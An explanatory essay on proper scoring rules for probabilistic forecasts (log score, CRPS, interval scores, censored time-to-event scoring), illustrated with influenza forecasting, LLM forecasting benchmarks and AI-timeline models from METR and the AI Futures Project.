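The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, an influenza forecasting competition, for many years. Teams predict the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like symptoms by giving a probability to each bin of 0.1 percentage points. According to *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), the CDC scored these forecasts with a log score that could never be worse than 10, then converted the mean log score back into a probability and called it "forecast skill".

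Cutting off the score this way also makes it slightly improper. Forecasters can improve their expected score by reporting zero for any bin they think has a probability below about 0.012%, because the cutoff limits their loss if that bin comes up and they can spread its probability over the other bins. With 131 bins, they could move at most 1.6% of the probability this way.

Another change, the "multibin" log score that FluSight used for several seasons, did much more damage. This score was the logarithm of the total probability that a forecast gave to bins within 0.5 percentage points of the outcome, so forecasters got credit for near misses. The rule is improper, and Bracher (2019) examines the practical effects in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*.

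Suppose a forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall in any of 11 neighbouring bins. Putting all the probability on the middle bin gives a perfect score of 0 wherever in that range the outcome falls, because the middle bin is at most five bins away. An honest report has a worse expected score of 0.30. The rule is equivalent to the log score of a blurred copy of the forecast, so forecasters do best by submitting a sharper forecast than they believe. Metaculus's floor also alters the forecast before scoring, but it moves 1% of the probability, while the blur adds a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

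The CDC switched to scoring forecasts by the probability they gave to the single correct bin, starting with the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to a letter by Bracher and the reply to it.

The next change was to drop the log score altogether. The hubs that collected COVID-19 forecasts in the United States and Europe asked teams for quantiles (values that the outcome will fall below with given probabilities) instead of bin probabilities. The European hub asks for 23, from 1% to 99%. A set of quantiles doesn't determine the density that the log score requires, so the hubs adopted the weighted interval score, and FluSight later did the same.

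The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an interval that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance to the nearest end. An 80% interval from 3.72 to 6.28 scores 2.56 if the outcome is 5 and about 19.7 if it is 8. The weighted interval score combines several intervals and the median, and it approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows.

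In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), Bracher, Ray, Gneiting and Reich argue that whether to heavily penalize a badly missed outcome depends on the application, and they concede that the CRPS may seem lenient in some cases. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) also warns that the CRPS can be lenient towards extreme errors. The hub format is more lenient still, because it doesn't record how a team spread the last 1% of probability at either end.

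Even so, Bosse and colleagues had to remove some wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these influenced the averages too much. They did this only to illustrate the effect of the log scale, and say a normal evaluation should keep such forecasts.

### When the choice of rule changes the ranking

In 2023, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred of Metaculus evaluated the platform's forecasts on 88 resolved continuous questions about AI. They compared the Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts weighted towards recent ones, with the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then makes the result more extreme. The mean CRPS was 0.096 for the Community Prediction, 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.172 for a uniform distribution.

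The Community Prediction was ahead of the Metaculus Prediction under both rules. Its log score was 0.969, against 0.842 for the Metaculus Prediction, and Metaculus's track record page counted higher log scores as better. A reader who looked up these scores at first concluded that the log score reversed the ranking, but later withdrew the claim.

The size of the lead depended on the rule. A Metaculus staff member said the two predictions were roughly level by CRPS, but the Community Prediction was ahead by log score. The Community Prediction had been overconfident on its worst questions, and making forecasts more extreme added to the overconfidence, which the log score penalizes more heavily than the CRPS does. The staff member found the theory behind local rules more appealing but thought that "in practice they likely add noise".

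*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) contains a real example of a reversal. The study tested 28 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, all since replaced by newer ones. The models read reports on simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game, and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury by giving five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The study then computed the rank correlation between the models' general capability and their forecasting accuracy, where a positive number means that more capable models tended to forecast better.

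Under the CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 for predictions 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for predictions 210 turns ahead (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The study found similar reversals in real data, including 1,339 measles seasons in US states before the vaccine. The table compares the CRPS with the Brier score, which the study applied to yes/no questions or to the probability of exceeding a chosen threshold.

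| Comparison | Correlation, CRPS | Correlation, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Game, numerical questions 210 turns ahead and separate yes/no questions | −0.42 | +0.45 |
| Game, the same forecasts scored both ways, for quantities that often decline | −0.51 | +0.50 |
| Measles, the same forecasts scored both ways, 16 weeks ahead | −0.40 | +0.28 to +0.55, depending on the threshold |

The CRPS is the Brier score added up over all thresholds, but the measles result is possible because the comparison used only thresholds between the 10% and 90% points of the actual outcomes. The CRPS also includes every threshold between the highest outcomes and the highest forecasts, which can be a very long range. More capable models recognised exponential growth and raised their 90% quantiles, which were far too high when the growth stopped.

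When Merrill and colleagues replaced the exponential growth in a simulated epidemic with linear growth followed by a similar crash, more capable models again did better under the CRPS. The correlation between capability and performance was +0.61, compared with −0.62 for the epidemic.

The result depends partly on whether the CRPS is computed in hours or in doublings. Suppose a forecast's 75% quantile is 80 hours and the outcome is 40 hours. Raising the 90% quantile from 100 to 10,000 hours adds about 320 hours to the CRPS, but only 0.22 doublings if the CRPS is computed on the log scale. In the study's comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1, the worst version's CRPS on the simulated epidemics had a mean of around $10^{54}$ and a median of about 23,000, so a few series determined the mean.

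Merrill and colleagues defend the original scale because they think the failure that matters is the absolute size of the overshoot. That is reasonable for hospital beds but harder to defend for time horizons, where a forecaster's main task is to predict the growth rate.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), the paper that introduces the game benchmark, averages the CRPS across question types measured in different units. It first divides the CRPS by 40 for numbers of cities, by 60 for numbers of technologies and by 2,000 for treasuries, and these divisors determine how much each type counts. Among the nine models in the paper's main comparison, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score and o3 had the best CRPS.

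Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluations use a rule that covers the tails, and name both the CRPS and the log score. The two may disagree here. In the example with the 40-hour outcome, raising the 90% quantile leaves the density at 40 hours unchanged, so the log score would not change.

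## Whether the result carries over to simulated forecasts of AI progress

Krüger and colleagues proved their theorems for forecasters who simulate from a posterior. METR and the AI Futures Project also simulate, but they choose most of their parameter distributions by judgement, and each run is deterministic once its parameters are set. The AI Futures Project also adjusts the simulated result before publishing a forecast. A scorer can still use the CRPS, but the log score is harder to use because the simulation doesn't supply a density.

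### How the two models produce a forecast

METR's model, which took about 15 hours to build and write up, follows four quantities over time. $S$ is software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a given amount of computing buys. $C$ is computing, $L$ is the number of human researchers, and $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Two equations connect them:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\sigma\big(v\,(\ln(CS)-\ln E)\big).$$

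Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $E$ is the value of $CS$ at which AI can do half the tasks. As $f$ rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, which speeds up research and raises $f$ further. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly software improvements get harder to find.

The parameter $v$ sets how fast automation rises with capability. To go from 50% to 99% automation, $CS$ has to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. METR puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million.

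Each run draws its own values for the uncertain parameters, five of which METR states as ranges, and solves the equations. The amount of computing and the number of researchers each follow a fixed path that is the same in every run. The number of researchers, for example, doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. The equations contain no random term, so the same parameter values always give the same date.

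METR's graphs show 40 simulation runs. Its note gives the median date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. If the dates had a standard deviation of two years, the median of 40 runs would have a standard error of about 0.4 years, so simulation error alone could produce a gap of that size.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by METR's count. Its original version extrapolates the time horizon as a function of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better software) until the time horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. Meanwhile, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Later stages add "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments.

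The AI Futures Project describes the parameters without data behind them as "intuitive guesses", and some of them change the forecast a great deal. METR notes that the parameter for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he cut the task length that an Automated Coder must manage with 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

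In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the capability that an Automated Coder requires. One uses AI company revenue and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The project also published a three-parameter version of the uplift method that fits on one line. If uplift is $u$ today and must reach $U$, and $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

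$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}.$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. If today's uplift is 1.04, which he considers something like a lower bound, the date becomes April 2030. All the uncertainty in such a forecast comes from uncertainty about the inputs. The full model is much more elaborate, but its parameter values also determine the whole trajectory. The forecast is a mixture of the three methods, and each author picks the weights.

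### Adjustments made after the simulation

The AI Futures Project's authors adjust their model's distribution before publishing it as their own view. In December 2025, Lifland moved the model's median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the median and widened the distribution in both directions.

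Halstead made more mechanical adjustments in August 2026. His model runs put 70% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he thought too confident, so he reduced these to 60% and 80% and reweighted the runs to match. Runs with a date before 2030 count for 0.86 each, those between 2030 and 2035 for about 1, and later ones for about 2. By the usual measure, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, the weighted runs are equivalent to about 90% as many equally weighted ones. Reweighting loses little precision, but it can't put any probability on a date that no run produced.

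Filtering discards many more runs. For the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up of 1.7. Even if they had kept every run at or above that figure, fewer than 400 of the 10,000 Kokotajlo runs would have remained. They also tried adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which leaves even fewer.

A scorer has to decide whether to score the simulation, which tests the model, or the adjusted forecast, which tests the forecaster. The two forecasts can differ by more than a year. The project's earlier model had a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He now thinks his median was closer.

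An adjusted forecast may not come as draws. Lifland gave his December view as three percentiles: 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2034. If we spread the probability between the last two percentiles evenly over the years, the log score is 4.9. If we spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale of time since the end of 2025, the log score is 3.8. The CRPS also differs between the two methods, by about two years. Resolving this requires a fuller statement of the forecast, and more simulation runs don't help.

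Since August, the project's forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. If a government slows development down, nobody can score the forecasts.

### Which of the theorems' assumptions hold

The theorems assume parameter draws from a posterior, but their proofs don't rely on the posterior coming from Bayes' rule. They require draws whose long-run distribution is the one that defines the forecast. If the draws come from a set of triangles that someone judged reasonable, the forecast distribution $F_0$ is the average over those triangles. The empirical CDF then converges to $F_0$ under the CRPS, provided that $F_0$ has a finite mean, which it doesn't if the milestone never arrives in some runs.

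The runs are independent. Correlation between parameters within a run, as in the AI Futures Model, doesn't change that. The $1/m$ formula for the CRPS therefore holds exactly for unweighted runs, and fair scores are unbiased. With METR's 40 runs, the ordinary CRPS of a correct forecast is 2.5% too high on average.

The log score theorems don't carry over. The theorem for the mixture-of-parameters estimate requires each parameter value to imply a continuous density for the outcome. In a deterministic model, the mixture is the empirical CDF, which has no density. The exact distribution $F_0$ may still have a density, since it averages over infinitely many parameter values, but we would have to estimate that density by smoothing the dates.

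The theorem for kernel estimates requires $F_0$ to lie within a bounded interval and to have a positive density everywhere in it. METR's parameter ranges are bounded, so its dates probably are too, but the density falls to zero at both ends. The earliest possible date occurs only when all five uncertain parameters are at the fast end of their ranges. If the triangular distributions are symmetric, the probability that all five fall in the fastest tenth of their ranges is about three in a billion. No practical number of runs would be enough to estimate the density there.

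Halstead's adjustments to "takeoff" are an even clearer problem for a density. Takeoff is the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for automated chip production, he drew a maximum length for each run, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. Any run that would have taken longer than its maximum is set to that maximum. The distribution therefore has positive probability at exactly two, five and ten years, which a density can't represent. The CDF simply jumps at those points, and the CRPS is easy to compute.

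### Using measurement noise to restore a density

A forecast of a measured quantity should include the error in the measurement. This also gives a deterministic model the density that it lacks. Suppose run $i$ gives a log time horizon of $x_i$, and the published measurement equals the true value plus a normal error with standard deviation $s$. Each run then implies a normal distribution for the measured outcome, and the mixture-of-parameters estimate is

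$$\hat f_m(y)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac1s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-x_i}{s}\right).$$

This is the same formula as the kernel density estimate with $s$ as the bandwidth. But $s$ describes the measurement, so it doesn't shrink as we add runs, and the estimate is right on average for the forecast of the measured value.

Measurement error at the frontier is large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, explains that the task set is nearly saturated and has few very long tasks. If we treat the error as normal on the log scale, this interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings.

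The earlier worked example had a standard normal forecast and an outcome four doublings above the median. Adding this noise lowers its exact log score from 8.92 to 5.53, because the forecast of the measured value is wider. With 1,000 runs, the simulation error then has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Without the noise, the kernel log scores in that example ranged from 6.7 to 13.3.

The remedy works only if the noise is large. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the error in the estimated density at the same outcome would typically be larger than the density itself, and the log score would be unreliable again.

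The scorer also has to know whether forecasters are predicting the true value or the measured one. If they report beliefs about the true value, and the added noise matches the real measurement error, the rule is proper. If their forecasts already allow for measurement error, adding it again rewards them for submitting a narrower distribution than they believe. The multibin log score used in influenza forecasting had the same fault.

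### Years that no run reached

For dates, a scorer can avoid densities by dividing time into years and scoring the probability forecast for the year in which the event happens. That probability is the share of runs in which the event happens in that year, and the log score is minus its logarithm.

Suppose a forecast gives some year an exact probability of 0.1%, and the event happens in that year. The exact log score is $-\ln 0.001=6.91$. The number of runs out of 1,000 that land in that year follows a binomial distribution, so the chance that they all miss it is $0.999^{1000}=37\%$, which would make the estimated log score infinite. There is a 37% chance that exactly one run lands in the year, which gives the correct 6.91, and an 18% chance that two do, which gives 6.21.

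| Runs | Expected runs in that year | Chance that no run hits it | Typical error in the log score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.04 | 96% | at least 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | about 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 100 | negligible | 0.1 |

With 10,000 runs, a year with a probability of 0.1% gets about 10 runs. That count is typically off by about $\sqrt{10}\approx3$, or roughly 30%, which moves the log score by about 0.3. The Brier score for that year hardly depends on whether any run hit it, since it is 1 if the forecast probability is zero and 0.998 if it is 0.1%.

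Extra runs of models like these take little compute, unlike extra runs of weather models or language models. Even if one run took a second, 10,000 would take less than three hours on a single processor. An infinite log score from 1,000 runs of a timelines model is therefore an avoidable mistake. Filtering makes this mistake more likely, because if only 400 runs remain, the chance that none lands in the year is 67%.

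### When the outcome itself is uncertain

A score also depends on the outcome, which for AI progress is often an estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the time horizons of 26 AI systems from METR's data on 228 software tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, but for 29% of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

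METR's method assumes that the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. If system $j$ has log odds $\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$ on a task that takes a person time $t$, its 50% time horizon is the $t$ at which the log odds are zero, so $\log_2 t=\alpha_j/\beta_j$. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the linear relationship with a flexible rising curve $g$ that all the systems share. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute task.

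The time horizon is now the $t$ at which $g(\log_2 t)=\alpha_j/\beta$. Where $g$ is flat, a small change in a system's estimated ability produces a large change in its time horizon. For six systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest systems, where the main source of error is a shortage of long tasks.

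The CRPS limits the damage. In its average-distance form, $\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\mathbb E|X-X'|$, only the first term depends on the outcome. Moving the outcome from $y$ to $y'$ changes each distance $|X-y|$ by at most $|y-y'|$, so

$$\big|\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)-\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y')\big|\le|y-y'|.$$

If a better estimator changes a time horizon by one doubling, each forecaster's CRPS changes by at most one doubling, and the gap between two forecasters changes by at most two. The change in the log score has no such limit. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, revising the horizon from $y$ to $y'$ changes the log score by $\big((y'-\mu)^2-(y-\mu)^2\big)/2\sigma^2$, which grows with the distance from the mean and with the precision of the forecast.

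Cotra's forecast shows how much this matters. In January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A normal distribution on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings fits these figures. Suppose METR's measurement at the end of the year had the same interval as its measurement of Opus 4.6. The table gives the scores for her forecast, and for one with half the spread, at the estimate and at both ends of the interval.

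| True time horizon | Log score, Cotra | Log score, half the spread | CRPS, Cotra | CRPS, half the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 4.10 | 13.5 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| 12 hours | 1.45 | 2.9 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 66 hours | 2.25 | 6.1 | 1.01 | 1.22 |

Moving the outcome from 5.3 to 12 hours changes the narrow forecast's log score by 10.6 and its CRPS by 1.18, the number of doublings between the two outcomes. Measurement error therefore affects both scores, but under the log score one badly measured outcome can outweigh many well-measured ones.

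The same caution applies to the speed-up that surprised the AI Futures Project. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Applying that share on a log scale to the estimate of 2 gives the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used, and applying it to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The forecast looks far worse at one end of that range than at the other.

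Recorded outcomes can also change after forecasts are scored. In its review of forecasts for 2025, the research group Epoch AI first recorded a top score of 66.3% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its absolute error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

### Proper scores on METR's own data

Nguyen and Fithian also had to show that their time horizons were better than METR's. Nobody can observe a true time horizon, so they scored predictions of whether an AI system succeeds at a given task, which can be observed. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted each statistical model to four groups and scored its predictions on the fifth.

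They used the log score, the Brier score and an "elementary" score that rates the time horizon directly. For a success probability $q$, the elementary score gives a penalty of $q$ whenever a system fails a task shorter than its $q$ time horizon, and $1-q$ whenever it succeeds at a longer one. With $q=0.8$, the penalty for failing a shorter task is four times the penalty for succeeding at a longer one.

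Every proper score for yes/no events is a weighted average of elementary scores $S_q$ over $q$, just as the CRPS adds up Brier scores over thresholds. The Brier score weights all values of $q$ equally:

$$\text{Brier}=2\int_0^1 S_q\,dq,\qquad \text{log score}=\int_0^1\frac{S_q}{q(1-q)}\,dq.$$

The weight in the log score grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If one model has a better elementary score at every $q$, it scores better under every proper rule.

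Nguyen and Fithian compared methods on four scores, including the elementary score at 50% and at 80%, with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 comparisons. In all 12, both of their models had better average scores than the baseline, a version of METR's method that gives all systems the same slope. The baseline did better than METR's original method in 11 of the 12.

For individual systems, however, most of the confidence intervals were too wide to show a difference. Only pooling all 26 systems gave convincing evidence. Repeated attempts add less evidence than independent ones would, because a system tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. If attempts were independent, a system would succeed at every attempt at a task or fail at every one in about 60% of cases, but the actual share was 83%.

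These comparisons have no simulation error, because each statistical model gives a formula or a numerical integral for the probability of success. The log score is therefore as easy to use here as any other rule.

### How many outcomes it takes to tell forecasters apart

Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. One forecaster reports exactly that, and another reports a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean that is too high by $\delta$ standard deviations. On an outcome $y$, the second forecaster's log score is worse by

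$$\tfrac12(y-\delta)^2-\tfrac12y^2=\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}-\delta y.$$

This difference has a mean of $\delta^2/2$ and a standard deviation of $\delta$. After $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is $\delta/\sqrt n$, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors when $n=16/\delta^2$. For forecasts half a standard deviation apart, that is 64 questions. A similar calculation gives 66 for the CRPS, so the choice of rule has almost no effect on the number of questions needed here.

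Even after 64 questions, the observed lead falls short of two standard errors half the time. An 80% chance of reaching two standard errors takes about 130 questions. A 50% chance takes only 16 questions if the forecaster is wrong by a full standard deviation, and only four if the error is two standard deviations.

For ordinary outcomes, simulation error is tiny compared with the variation between questions. A kernel log score from 1,000 draws has a simulation error of about 0.04 near the middle of the forecast, while the difference between the two forecasters' scores varies by 0.5 from question to question. Removing the simulation error entirely would reduce the number of questions needed by about one in 64. This doesn't hold for outcomes far out in the tail, and forecasts of AI progress have had several of those.

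Reviews of AI forecasts cover far fewer than 64 questions. Epoch AI reviewed an 11-question survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. One question became unanswerable when OpenAI dropped the risk category it asked about. Seven of the 11 questions asked for a number, and some respondents also gave 80% intervals.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
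|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software fixes | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
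| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The OSWorld share may still refer to the uncorrected score of 66.3%. Over all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents intended. But the intervals aren't 906 independent tests, because all the respondents forecast the same seven outcomes. If revenue had grown more slowly, dozens of the intervals that missed would have contained the outcome.

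On the AI research benchmarks, the survey also found no statistically significant difference in mean score between respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 and the rest ($p=0.39$). The first group's mean was −0.014 and the second's was +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found much larger errors. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He had predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but AI was already at 53% at the end of 2025. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic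 to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his interval or was on course to. The other two forecasts were much too low. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five 26% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence about his calibration. The size of the misses is more informative, but measuring it requires the whole distribution, not just the interval.

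In his worst forecast, on a yes/no question, Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, his log score is 2.66 and his Brier score is 0.86. A forecaster who had said 1% would have a log score of 4.61 and a Brier score of 0.98, so the log score separates the two much more clearly. Both forecasters state their probability directly, so their scores contain no simulation error that could offset this advantage.

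Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so his forecasts on several benchmarks were all too low. Questions that share a cause like this are not independent. If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of 0.1, then $n$ questions count as only $n/(1+0.1(n-1))$ independent ones. By this formula, 64 questions count as about nine, and adding more can never raise the count above ten. Ten independent questions can separate forecasters whose means differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, but not forecasters who are half a standard deviation apart.

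## Scoring forecasts of dates when the event may be late or never come

A forecast of an AI milestone's date is harder to score than a forecast of the time horizon on a known day, because the milestone may come long after we want to score the forecast, or never. Suppose ten simulation runs in 2026 put a milestone at the start of 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2037 and 2045, and in the other two runs it never arrives. The milestone actually arrives at the start of 2033.

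### Why "never" makes the CRPS infinite

Two of the ten runs never reach the milestone, so the forecast's CDF stays at 0.8 from 2045 onwards. The step function at the outcome is 1 from 2033 onwards, so from 2045 the gap between them is 0.2, and each further year adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the CRPS. If the milestone never arrived, the step function would stay at 0 and each further year would add 0.8² = 0.64. The CRPS is infinite in both cases, and would still be infinite if the forecast gave "never" only a 1% chance.

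If a scorer stops adding in some distant year, the score depends on which year. The same forecast and outcome give a score of 2.69 years if the range ends in 2060 and 8.29 years if it ends in 2200. A rival forecast that was certain of 2036 was three years off and scores 3 years in both cases. The ten-run forecast therefore beats the rival if the range ends by 2067 and loses if it ends in 2068 or later.

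A long tail can make the expected CRPS infinite even if the event is sure to happen eventually. Lifland's August 2026 forecast of the Automated Coder had a median wait of 3.4 years and a 10% chance of a wait longer than 44 years. Between those two points, the probability of a longer wait falls by a factor of 5 while the wait grows by a factor of 13. If the tail continued in the same way, the mean would be infinite, because a finite mean requires the probability to fall faster than the wait grows. Every report, including the honest one, would then have an infinite expected CRPS, so the expected score wouldn't reward honest reporting.

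Scoring the logarithm of the wait would give this tail a finite mean, but a 20% probability of "never" would still add 0.04 to the score for each doubling of the range.

### Fixing an end date in advance

Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, give a method for forecasts of floods and strong winds that also works for milestones:

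1. Choose an end date $\tau$ before the outcome is known.
2. Replace every draw later than $\tau$, including every "never", with $\tau$.
3. If the event has not happened by $\tau$, set the outcome to $\tau$ as well.
4. Compute the CRPS of the new draws and the new outcome as usual.

Write $[x]_\tau$ for the earlier of $x$ and $\tau$. For a forecast made at time 0, the result is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_\tau(F,y)=\int_0^\tau\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb E\big|[X]_\tau-[y]_\tau\big|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big|[X]_\tau-[X']_\tau\big|.$$

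The integral adds up the Brier scores for the questions "will it happen by date $z$?" over every $z$ up to the end date. It is a threshold-weighted CRPS, with weight 1 on dates before $\tau$ and 0 on later ones. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) traces this family of scores to Matheson and Winkler's 1976 paper and a 2011 paper by Gneiting and Ranjan.

Like the tail-weighted CRPS, the rule is proper because its weights are fixed in advance, here by the end date. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest probability for every date up to $\tau$. How they divide the remaining probability between later dates and "never" does not affect the score. Taggart and colleagues call such a rule strictly locally proper.

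The table scores the ten-run forecast at two end dates, the start of 2030 and the start of 2036.

| | End date 2030 | End date 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws after step 2 | 2027, 2028, 2029, and seven at 2030 | 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2032, 2034, and four at 2036 |
| Outcome after step 3 | 2030 (not yet happened) | 2033 |
| Average distance from draws to outcome | 0.60 | 3.10 |
| Half the average distance between draws | 0.46 | 1.89 |
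| CRPS up to the end date, in years | 0.14 | 1.21 |
| Fair version | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Rival who was certain of 2036 | 0 | 3 |

The integral gives the same numbers. Up to 2030, the CDF is 0.1 in 2027, 0.2 in 2028 and 0.3 in 2029, and the squares of these values add up to 0.14.

The simulation error is as small as for an ordinary CRPS, and with independent draws the fair version again removes the average excess. The simulation can also stop at the end date, because for runs in which the event hasn't happened by then, the score needs only their number. Taggart and colleagues used this score to compare two river forecasting systems that look only seven days ahead, one with 12 draws and one with 32. In more than 81% of the 665 forecast rounds, the river took longer than seven days to reach the minor flood level. The fair scores still differed, at 3.29 hours for the system with 12 draws and 3.74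 hours for the other.

The score still depends on the end date, but the scorer now has to justify that choice before seeing the result. Taggart and colleagues interpret the score as average accuracy for people whose decisions depend on whether the event happens by some date before $\tau$. Someone planning for the next ten years could reasonably choose an end date ten years away. Taggart and colleagues also suggest plotting the mean Brier score against the date $z$, which shows the dates for which each forecaster scored better.

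### Scoring a milestone that has not happened yet

If the event has not happened by the start of 2030 and we score the forecast then, the score is the sum of $F(z)^2$ over dates $z$ up to that point, where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the event happens by $z$. It therefore only penalises probability on dates that have already passed. While $F(z)$ is 50%, each further year of waiting adds 0.25 years to the penalty, and while it is 90%, each year adds 0.81 years.

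Early scores are weak evidence about the quality of forecasts that put the event further away. The rival who was certain of 2036 has a perfect score in 2030, as would someone who had ruled out the milestone altogether, but is far behind by 2036. For a forecast made in August 2026 that gave a 5% chance of arrival by December 2026, the loss so far is at most 0.0008 years, or about seven hours.

No scoring rule can evaluate the part of the forecast that lies after the end date. If we changed the runs at 2037 and 2045 to "never", the forecast would give 40% to "never" instead of 20%, and both scores in the table would stay the same. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about medical studies. With only two years of follow-up, any estimate of a patient's five-year risk depends on extrapolation.

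For this reason, a forecaster who publishes only an expected date can't be scored this way. Two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to $\tau$ but have different means, and Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule with a fixed end date can reward forecasters for reporting their mean honestly. Medians and other percentiles don't have this problem, because we can replace a percentile later than $\tau$ with $\tau$.

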